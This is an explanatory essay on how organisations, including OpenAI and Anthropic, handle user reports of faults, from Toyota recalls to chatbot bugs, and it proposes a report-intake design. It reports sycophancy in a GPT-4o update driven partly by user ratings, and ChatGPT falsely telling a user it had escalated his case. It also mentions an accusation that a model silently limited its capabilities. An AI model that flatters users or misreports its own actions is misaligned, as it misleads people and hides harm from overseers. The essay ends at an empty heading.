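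In NHTSA's investigations of sudden acceleration in Toyota and Lexus cars, a few complaints with an unusual symptom revealed more than a much larger number with the familiar one. From 2003 to 2006, the agency examined four petitions, some of which blamed the electronic throttle, and attributed the incidents to pedal error. But in 2007, its analysts noticed five complaints in which the car had kept accelerating at high speed and the brakes had gradually become less effective. Investigators found that loose rubber floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal.

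Toyota recalled the mats, but in August 2009 a trapped pedal in a Lexus caused a crash near San Diego that killed four people. Toyota then recalled nearly eight million vehicles over trapped and sticking pedals and paid $48.8 million in civil penalties (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2011). Complaints surged. NHTSA and NASA, which NHTSA had asked to examine the throttle, both attributed the timing and number of the complaints mainly to publicity, according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011).

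This time investigators had an independent record of what many drivers had done. NHTSA selected 58 Toyota Camry crashes in which the car's event recorder was likely to hold data. It set aside six crashes without usable data and 12 that did not look like unintended acceleration. One of the remaining 40 involved a trapped pedal, and NHTSA attributed the other 39 to pedal error. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more it showed braking only in the last second or at impact. The sample was small and not random, but the recordings matched what pedal error would produce.

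NASA found two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide: an undetected software failure, or two simultaneous faults in the pedal sensors. If double sensor faults were causing crashes, single faults should have been much more common than double ones and led to many repairs, but there was no such pattern in the warranty records. NASA also found no software error that would explain the complaints, though it cautioned that no practical amount of testing could prove the software free of faults. The National Academies judged that NHTSA was justified in closing the investigation, but advised it to keep looking for vehicle features that make pedal errors more likely.

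Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm critical of the study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it reached its conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 Camry crash after a software expert testified that defects in the throttle code could have caused it. The verdict concerned one crash and does not overturn the recorder data from the others. The evidence supports pedal error as the main cause of the low-speed crashes, but it cannot rule out a rare electronic fault.

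### When severity justifies an investigation

A report that is probably wrong can still deserve an investigation if the possible harm is great enough. A simple rule is to investigate when:

p × d × H > C

Here p is the probability that the fault is real, d is the chance that an investigation would find a real fault, H is the harm that finding it would prevent, and C is the cost of investigating. H includes harm to everyone, not only to the owner.

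Suppose, with invented figures, that a specific report about a radiation machine has a 4.8% chance of being right. Finding the fault would prevent $20 million of harm, and a $50,000 investigation would find it half the time. The expected benefit is 0.048 × 0.5 × $20 million = $480,000, almost ten times the cost. The investigation would be worthwhile if the report had any more than a 0.5% chance of being right. Now suppose the report concerns a misaligned column on an invoice, and finding the fault would save only $10,000. The same investigation wouldn't be worthwhile even if the report were certainly true, but a ten-minute check might be.

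Deciding whether to stop the machine needs a separate calculation, because delaying treatment harms patients. If a week's pause would do $300,000 of harm and a real fault would do $5 million in the same week, the hospital should pause when the probability of a fault exceeds 6%. One report, which puts the probability at 4.8%, would justify an investigation while treatment continued under closer supervision. A second independent report would raise it to 20% and justify switching the machine off.

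Now suppose that the engineers fail to reproduce the fault. Their test would have missed a real one half the time, so the probability falls only to:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

This is still above 6%, so the machine should stay off. The Tyler hospital instead resumed treatment after AECL's failed tests, with fatal results.

Anyone could demand an investigation by claiming that a catastrophe is about to happen, because with a large enough H, even an absurd claim would pass the test. Nobody can investigate everything, so an owner should rank reports by expected benefit per dollar and begin with cheap checks, such as looking at the logs or asking the person exactly what happened. A vague claim of disaster that fails all of these checks will soon rank below a more specific report.

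The opposite mistake is to set p so low that no harm could justify an investigation, as AECL might have done by relying on its four-in-a-billion estimate, which left out software errors. If there is a 10% chance that such an analysis has overlooked something important, and a 10% chance that the reported fault is real in that case, then p is at least 1%, twice the level at which the radiation machine in the example is worth investigating.

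## What have AI developers done with their users' reports?

OpenAI said in April 2026 that 900 million people used ChatGPT every week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). If one in 10,000 of them complained in a week, the company would receive 90,000 complaints. Engineers can't investigate that many one by one, so AI developers also rely on evaluations, which are standard tests of a model's ability or behavior, and on A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the aggregate results. In three failures that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since described in detail, the test results looked fine while people were noticing that something was wrong.

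### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's own testers sensed a problem before the release. Experienced staff talk to each new version before launch, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and none of the launch evaluations measured it.

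The evaluations OpenAI did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

A comment that the model felt slightly off was weak evidence of a fault on its own. It was about as vague as a complaint that "my accounts are wrong", and testers may well say the same about updates that turn out fine. But asking the testers for examples would have taken little effort, and a few transcripts of the model encouraging a bad idea would have been much stronger evidence.

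OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to let problems with a model's behavior block future launches even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle.

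### How ratings differ from complaints

In this episode, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the new version, and they were also among the results it compared in A/B tests.

In this training method, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a man pastes in an angry message to his sister and asks whether he should send it. One reply advises him to wait until morning, and another tells him he is right to be furious and should send it now. The scores below are invented.

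| Reply | Score from other signals | Score from users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait until morning" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| "Send it now" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight of users' ratings from 10% to 40% shifts training from favoring the cautious reply to favoring the agreeable one. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened with its update. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the shift larger because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

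The man's thumbs-up records only that he liked the reply when he read it. Training averages it with many other ratings and changes the model without anyone having to decide whether the advice was good. If he regretted sending the message, he could complain to OpenAI the next day and explain what the advice had led to. Someone could then read the conversation and ask why the model had given that advice. His sister could complain too, although she could never have rated the reply.

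A good result on the A/B test was also weak evidence that the update was an improvement, because the test counted thumbs-ups and OpenAI had trained the new version partly to earn them.

### Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, began to report that its replies had become worse. Anthropic at first had trouble telling these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. Anthropic described the bugs on September 17 in a postmortem, an organization's own written account of a failure, its causes and the planned changes.

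The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic accidentally sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers it was preparing for very long inputs. The replies from those servers were worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to them. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

The second began on August 25, when a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some programmers got code with obvious errors.

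The third appeared at about the same time, in the step where the model chooses its next word:

1. The model gives every possible next word a probability.
2. To avoid nonsense, the software keeps only the most probable words, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the total, and picks one of them at random.
3. To save time, Anthropic found the most probable words with a fast, approximate method.
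4. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results.

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

The bugs affected people very unevenly. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the first bug was active had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can reach this many people because each person sends so many. Even at the original rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had this chance of reaching a wrong server at least once:

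1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30%

In practice, once one message had gone to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too, so some people had long runs of bad replies while others had none. Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service were very unlikely to notice anything, because the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests there. Users' reports could therefore contradict one another even when each was accurate.

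Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right, chance alone will typically shift its score by about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruins 0.8% of replies would lower the score by about 0.6 points, which is too small to notice. A normal score would be almost no evidence against the users' reports.

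The investigation was harder because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude, but they also kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic, because the company had no clear way to match online reports with recent changes.

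Anthropic handled the third bug more cautiously than AECL handled the malfunction in Tyler. On September 4 it reversed the faulty change for Claude Haiku 3.5, where it had observed the bug. It then noticed that users' reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change there too. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but reversed the change for that model anyway. This was an easier decision than shutting down a radiation machine, because the safer method was only slightly less efficient.

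The public learned the scale of the problem in steps. On September 9, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and said that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The figures of 16% and 30% came out eight days later. Earlier that summer, the company had reported bugs that affected two other models for 56.5 hours (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025).

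Some users had accused Anthropic of deliberately lowering the quality to cope with demand, which the company denied. If its account is accurate, these users, like the Audi drivers, were right that something was unusual but wrong about the cause. Outsiders can't check this, because only Anthropic can see its servers.

Some engineers thought that the company had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests (which check small pieces of software separately) and objected that Anthropic planned only to rely more on evaluations. The objection has some merit, since evaluations had just failed to catch the bugs. But Anthropic also added tests for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' feedback.

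### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the tool had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | It lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits | The tool seemed less intelligent |
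| March 26 to April 10 | It cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated this at every later turn | The tool forgot why it had done things, repeated itself and probably used up subscribers' allowances faster |
| April 16 to April 20 | It told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final reply | The code got worse |

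According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but again had trouble telling the reports from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems.

Some employees were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the second problem harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed the model's reasoning also hid the problem in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took over a week to find the cause. AECL's engineers had a similar difficulty with the Therac-25, because they typed too slowly to trigger its fault.

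The third change, an instruction in the system prompt, had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Meanwhile, users and Anthropic were arguing in public. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, found that between late February and early March Claude had begun reading less code before editing it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data. He said the tool had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, but the model was not reasoning less (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

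Each was partly right. Anthropic had changed the display, but it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning and, starting March 26, accidentally discarded some of the model's reasoning. Neither of these changes to reasoning explains a decline that began in late February, so the postmortem doesn't confirm the whole analysis. Cherny also mentioned an early February change that let the model decide how much to reason, and this may have contributed to the decline.

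Many users felt that Anthropic had blamed them. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai complained that the Claude Code team had been "gaslighting" people who raised concerns, until they began to doubt their own work. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, saying it had fully documented the causes and shipped the fixes. Nolan quotes no statement in which the company directly blamed users, and Anthropic had announced the lower setting in a message inside the tool. But telling customers that they have misread their data, when there really is a fault, may discourage them as much as telling them they caused it.

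Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits the bug but not the first change, because the company's own tests had shown that medium reasoning gave slightly less intelligent results in return for much shorter waits. It later agreed with users that this was the wrong tradeoff. People who suspected a deliberate reduction were therefore partly right, although Anthropic denied their further suspicion that it was degrading the model because it was short of computing power.

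Estimates of the damage differed widely. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, while Anthropic's figure was 3%. Both could be right, because Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, while Anthropic's figure came from one evaluation of one change.

On April 23 Anthropic published its postmortem, reset all subscribers' usage limits and thanked the people who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples online. It called them "the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

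Another dispute followed in June, when Fortune reported that critics had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because a newer model, Claude Fable 5, silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. Better bug detection would not prevent a dispute like this, because a developer that restricts its own model already knows about the restriction.

### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

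In all three failures, many people noticed a problem at about the same time, and the developer could fix it for everyone by reversing a change. A report of personal harm may come from only one person, and the harm may have no obvious fix.

During a 21-day conversation in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Google's Gemini chatbot helped him see that this was false. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update before the conversation began, but ChatGPT still tended to agree too readily.

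Brooks tried to report the conversation so that OpenAI could fix the problem for others. ChatGPT told him that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". According to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. These claims were false, because ChatGPT could not request a human review. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and later studied the whole conversation, found them so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

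A false confirmation can be worse than no confirmation, because someone who thinks a report has reached the company has little reason to send another, and the company can't know that one is missing.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, the replies were largely generic or beside the point. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the staff offered advice on personalization settings and did not escalate the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. The possible harm was severe, and reading the excerpts would have been an easy first check.

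Adler also found that OpenAI could have detected the problem without Brooks's help. The company already had software that could recognize when ChatGPT was validating a user too much, but it had not connected those warnings to the rest of its safety process.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The changes included directing people to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions. These changes might prevent another conversation like his, but in the reply Nolan quotes, the company did not explain why its support staff had failed to escalate Brooks's report.

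Adler had left OpenAI with a public warning about AI safety, so he was not a neutral observer. But he had the full transcript, and OpenAI confirmed that the chatbot's claims were false. The greater limitation is that one case can't show how often support staff miss such reports.

According to Built In, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has received more than 200 complaints that mention ChatGPT since its launch in November 2022. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the commission that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. These numbers are small for products with hundreds of millions of users, which could mean either that the harm is rare or that few people think of complaining to a federal agency.

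### Two studies of users' experiences

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for similar experiences among other chatbot users. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, they collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used an AI model to extract the problems people mentioned and sort them into seven categories from a US government framework for AI risk. The model chose the right category for 87% of 200 entries that the researchers had coded themselves.

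Of the 32,302 problems in the results, 58% concerned validity and reliability, such as invented facts and inconsistent answers. Only about 120 (0.37%) concerned inadequate channels for feedback, and about as many concerned a refusal to acknowledge errors. Users of Gemini, Claude and Mistral wrote that nobody had answered their feedback and support emails.

Developers could be handling reports badly despite these low percentages, which are shares of all the problems people mentioned. Most of those people may never have tried to report anything. If only 200 of them had contacted a developer and 120 had received no useful answer, the failure rate would be 60%, but inadequate feedback would still account for only 0.37% of the problems.

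The sorting was also rough. For example, one comment that the researchers list as a report of unfairness says that people now treat products like rival teams. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of all chatbot users and that their collection method favored popular posts.

Interviews that Eom and colleagues conducted in November 2025 show in more detail what can happen to a report. The 20 participants, recruited from eight Reddit communities for people with AI companions, had used companions for four months to five years.

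One participant's AI companion developed a sexual fetish that the participant had not asked for. Neither the company's support nor tips from other users stopped the behavior, and the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The participant said a lead developer told people with similar complaints that they "must have said it somewhere, and the AI picked up on it". The participant also said that critical posts disappeared and that people who asked questions in good faith were blocked.

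The developer's explanation could be right, because a companion's replies depend partly on what its user has written, and people can steer it toward a subject without meaning to. But the same explanation could be given for almost any complaint about a reply, much as user error could be blamed for almost any shortfall in a Horizon branch. A developer would need to read the conversation to test the explanation.

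Other complaints concern behavior that the developer may have intended. One participant felt stigmatized when ChatGPT's safety system changed the tone of its replies during an emotional conversation. This person had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and said the company had ignored it for more than a month. Other participants supported safeguards in some situations, such as conversations about suicide, so a developer can believe a complaint about a safeguard and still have good reason to keep it.

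Fear of ridicule can also keep people from reporting problems in places where others might recognize the problems. One participant posted about a companion and received so much abuse that the post was gone within two hours. The participant had also received death threats.

The interviews give only the users' side. They probably also missed many people who had quit over a bad experience, because Eom and colleagues recruited from communities of people still interested in companions. Only a few participants described trying to report harm, too few to estimate how often companies respond badly.

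### How the responses compare with the earlier cases

OpenAI and Anthropic repaired their products much faster than the organizations in the four historical cases accepted that anything was wrong:

| Failure | Fault first reached users | Developer accepted a problem | Repairs complete | Detailed public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | About April 29 | May 2 |
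| Claude | August 5, 2025 | By September 2 | September 18 | September 17 |
| Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | By April 7 | April 20 | April 23 |

OpenAI took about five days from the start of the release to repair the problem, and Anthropic took six to seven weeks each time. AECL took ten months to recognize a software problem, Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Post Office defended Horizon for about two decades. The AI developers also disclosed their own mistakes within days of the repair, whereas courts and inquiries had to uncover much of what the Post Office and the Australian government had known.

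AI developers' quick responses fit the self-interest explanation, and do not mean that they are more willing to believe people. They could reverse a change for everyone within days, and they had no convictions to reopen or unlawful debts to refund. Unhappy Claude Code customers could also switch to a rival, while a subpostmaster could not choose different accounting software.

Claude Code's users were also harder to dismiss than most. Many were programmers who could examine the tool's behavior, and some had large audiences. Brooks had neither advantage when he wrote to support, and accepting his report would have meant admitting that the product had seriously harmed someone. His experience was more like that of the subpostmasters who called the helpline. However, poor training or a heavy workload could explain the support team's replies just as well as self-interest could.

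Developers also choose which failures to describe. Adler warned in a post that Santa Clara University quotes that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A postmortem about a fault that engineers found and fixed is embarrassing, but it also shows the company responding. A company that wrongly dismissed a report and never revisited it will not publish a postmortem about it.

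OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose in these postmortems how many reports they had received, how many they investigated or how many turned out to be right. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often reports are right or how often developers wrongly dismiss them. If users reported 50 real faults in a year and the developer published postmortems on three, readers would see the same three postmortems whether the developer had fixed or ignored the other 47.

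## How should an AI developer collect and sort reports?

Brooks's emails reached OpenAI's support staff and went no further. A developer can design its intake and triage so that a report isn't dropped even when its first reader thinks the user is mistaken. Each of the nine steps below addresses a way reports have failed. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure at an AI company.

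| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offer a channel that reaches a person | ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had escalated his conversation | One case, and an analogy with aviation |
| 2. Record what an investigator will need | Staff cannot check a vague complaint | Small user studies |
| 3. Allow "cause unknown" | Post Office helplines treated shortfalls as branch errors | A review of AI incidents, and the earlier cases |
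| 4. Score severity, breadth and confidence separately | A dangerous but doubtful report sinks in the queue | Hospital research on severity, and expert opinion |
| 5. Send acute harm down a fast route | Brooks described serious harm and got generic advice | Analogy with aviation |
| 6. Reproduce the fault on the user's version | Some Anthropic staff were using a different version | The earlier cases |
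| 7. Pool reports from every channel | Many subpostmasters heard that they were the only ones | Tests on past vaccine reports, and a study of one AI product |
| 8. Recheck a random sample of closed reports | Outsiders, and perhaps developers, don't know how many real faults staff dismiss | Sampling theory, but no test on complaints |
| 9. Reply with reasons | Dutch parents did not learn which documents were missing | The earlier cases |

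The invented painkiller example shows how the steps fit together. A chatbot told a woman to wait two hours between doses. She took the second dose, then read in the leaflet that she should have waited six.

### A channel the chatbot cannot fake

She needs a clearly labeled way to report the answer, separate from the thumbs-down icon. Ordinary software should run the form, store the report and issue a numbered receipt, so that none of these steps depends on what the model writes. If she asks the chatbot to report its own answer, it can open the form for her. The model could still invent a receipt number, so she also needs a page outside the conversation that lists every report the developer has received from her. This design follows from Brooks's experience. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots falsely claim to have passed on a report, or whether receipts keep users from being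 misled.

The channel also has to be easy to find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offered, so an ordinary patient is unlikely to find them. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

A developer must also decide who may report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the basic choices in any government system for reporting harmful events, along with what to report, what details to give and who receives them. The woman's husband or pharmacist should be able to report the answer without creating an account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggested that the government consider a national phone line for advocacy groups. An AI developer would benefit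 from a similar line for pharmacists and charities, who may see the same mistake several times.

### What makes people willing to report

Some people who find the reporting channel don't use it because they fear the consequences. Aviation has half a century of experience with this problem. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

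The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA could penalize pilots, and the airline pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the information. NASA took over in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings of NASA. The difference suggests that people care a great deal about who reads their reports, though other things may also have changed between the two programs.

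NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers confidentiality and limited immunity. NASA removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the person's name, and destroys the original report after analysis. According to the FAA, it may not ask who filed a report, and NASA may not reveal who did. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The immunity covers penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

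- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports as evidence against people, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

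A chatbot user who reports an error may worry that the developer will close their account or accuse them of jailbreaking, much as a pilot may worry about losing a certificate. A developer could promise not to punish users for accidental rule violations they reveal in honest reports. Because it is judging its own product, it can't be as independent as NASA is when it collects pilots' reports, so it should make it easy for users to send a copy of their report to an outside body.

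Support staff have more in common with pilots, since they see problems at work and may fear for their careers. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian benefits agency consult frontline staff when it designs programs and give them an open way to send feedback, which managers should review and answer. It also recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. These recommendations are the judgment of one inquiry, which did not test them. They would help most where managers don't know about a problem. But Taylor's warning reached a secretary who already knew about averaging, so staff also need a way to report problems to someone outside their own management.

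### What to record

Every extra question on a report form makes some people give up, but nobody can investigate a report that contains only the words "bad answer". Form length varied widely across the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey. One OpenAI form had seven fields and another organization's had 53.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI problems, requires six fields and offers up to 30. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal, so a "yes" to the last question stops the form and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file, which the person can download or send to several developers, security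 agencies and public databases at once.

FLARE-AI builds on a proposal for disclosing flaws that Longpre and colleagues published in 2025. According to Dai and colleagues, the proposal reviews the relevant law and policy, classifies existing ways to disclose flaws, and provides a sample worksheet for a flaw report. Like the proposal, FLARE-AI doesn't restrict what counts as a flaw, so people can report a danger before it has hurt anyone.

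The woman with the painkiller would answer yes, no and no. Her app should then fill in the details she is unlikely to know, including the time, the exact model version and its settings. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know how someone reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. With her permission, the app should attach the conversation, including earlier messages where she might have named a different medicine.

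She then only has to say what happened, whether it hurt anyone and what answer she expected. Staff can check her expected answer, "six hours, according to the leaflet", in a minute.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested similar questions with people looking for bias in AI-generated images. Their system shows the images from two prompts side by side and gives examples of harmful results. Users then describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the problem. Other users can discuss the report.

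In the trial, 45 university students filed 164 reports, and 31 of the students said the structure helped them express their thoughts. Ten industry practitioners reviewed the results and found them useful. Comparing prompts seems to have helped students notice problems. Students compared prompts in 74% of the reports, and one noticed that the images of "Pakistani people" were of poor quality only after looking at those of "Indian people". Students who viewed more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted close variations on the examples. A developer that illustrates its form with a complaint about medicine may therefore get more complaints about medicine.

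Dozens of the students' reports were still hard to interpret. No comparison group used a plain text box, so the trial didn't measure how much the questions improved the reports. The evidence for FLARE-AI is weaker. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model. No one has tested how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports or the speed of triage.

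### Sorting before anyone knows the cause

The employee who opens the woman's report can't yet tell whether the model made a mistake, she misread the answer, or the leaflet is for a different strength of tablet. If the only choices are "system fault" and "user error", the employee has to guess, and a wrong guess can end the investigation. A third choice, "cause unknown", removes the need to guess. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable in such reports.

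A report with this label has to stay open, though. The hospital in Yakima recorded its first patient's burn as "cause unknown" and kept using its Therac-25. Staff should keep such a report in the pool they search for similar cases and set a date to review it again.

Staff should also score the possible harm, the number of people affected and their confidence that the report is right, and keep these scores apart. With invented scores out of five, averaging them would put a spelling mistake ahead of a possible overdose:

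| Report | Severity | Breadth | Confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time between painkiller doses | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Misspelled word in a menu | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best evidence for a separate severity score comes from Reader and Gillespie's study of English hospitals, in which the severity of complaints was associated with mortality but their number was not. Researchers who advised on FLARE-AI said that harm to one person and harm to society need separate scores, because sycophancy, for example, can seem minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

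The developer should fast-track any report with the highest severity score, whatever its other scores. The form can first ask whether anyone may need medical help now. If the answer is yes, it should immediately show the person reporting how to reach emergency services or a poison center, and alert an employee on call. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether the chatbot was wrong.

In aviation, two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days and can alert the organizations able to correct a hazard. Five days would be far too slow for an overdose, but the system shows that fast alerts can lead to action. In the system's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alert bulletins and received answers to 108. Action was under way on 70. Alerts have also remained rare, with about 8,150 from 2.3 million reports by 2026, or roughly one in 280. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many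 accidents the system has prevented.

### Using AI to sort complaints about AI

Careful scoring takes time. If ChatGPT's users sent 90,000 complaints a week, as in the earlier estimate, OpenAI would receive nearly as many in a week as ASRS received in all of 2023 (106,087). At two minutes each, reading them once would take 75 people working 40 hours a week. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, but a smaller one might not be able to, and complaints can surge overnight.

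Software can do some of the sorting. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback on an AI product that writes up doctors' appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors wrote 467 comments on 50,123 appointments. The researchers sorted them in three stages:

1. Software grouped comments with similar meanings. It left 148 of the 467 in a category for "noise", although they clearly contained safety problems.
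2. The researchers removed 77 comments that were not about safety, such as requests for new features, and ran the software again. The new groups were clearer. The largest contained 72 comments on medication errors, including incorrect dosages.
3. A language model summarized each group, and did so reasonably well.

This is encouraging for a developer that wants to find common themes. But if the hospital had discarded the "noise" after the first stage, it would have lost almost a third of the comments. The study did not measure how often the software grouped comments correctly, or whether it would have caught an urgent one in time.

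A model that sorts complaints may share the fault that people are complaining about. If it has learned that two hours between doses is correct, it may conclude that the woman is wrong. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model identify the topic and the possible harm without judging who is right. A simple rule can send every report that mentions both a medicine and an injury to a person, whatever the model concludes. Reports may also contain text written to manipulate the model. For both reasons, software should be able to raise a report's priority or link it to similar ones, but only a person should be able to close it.

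### Reproducing the fault on the user's version

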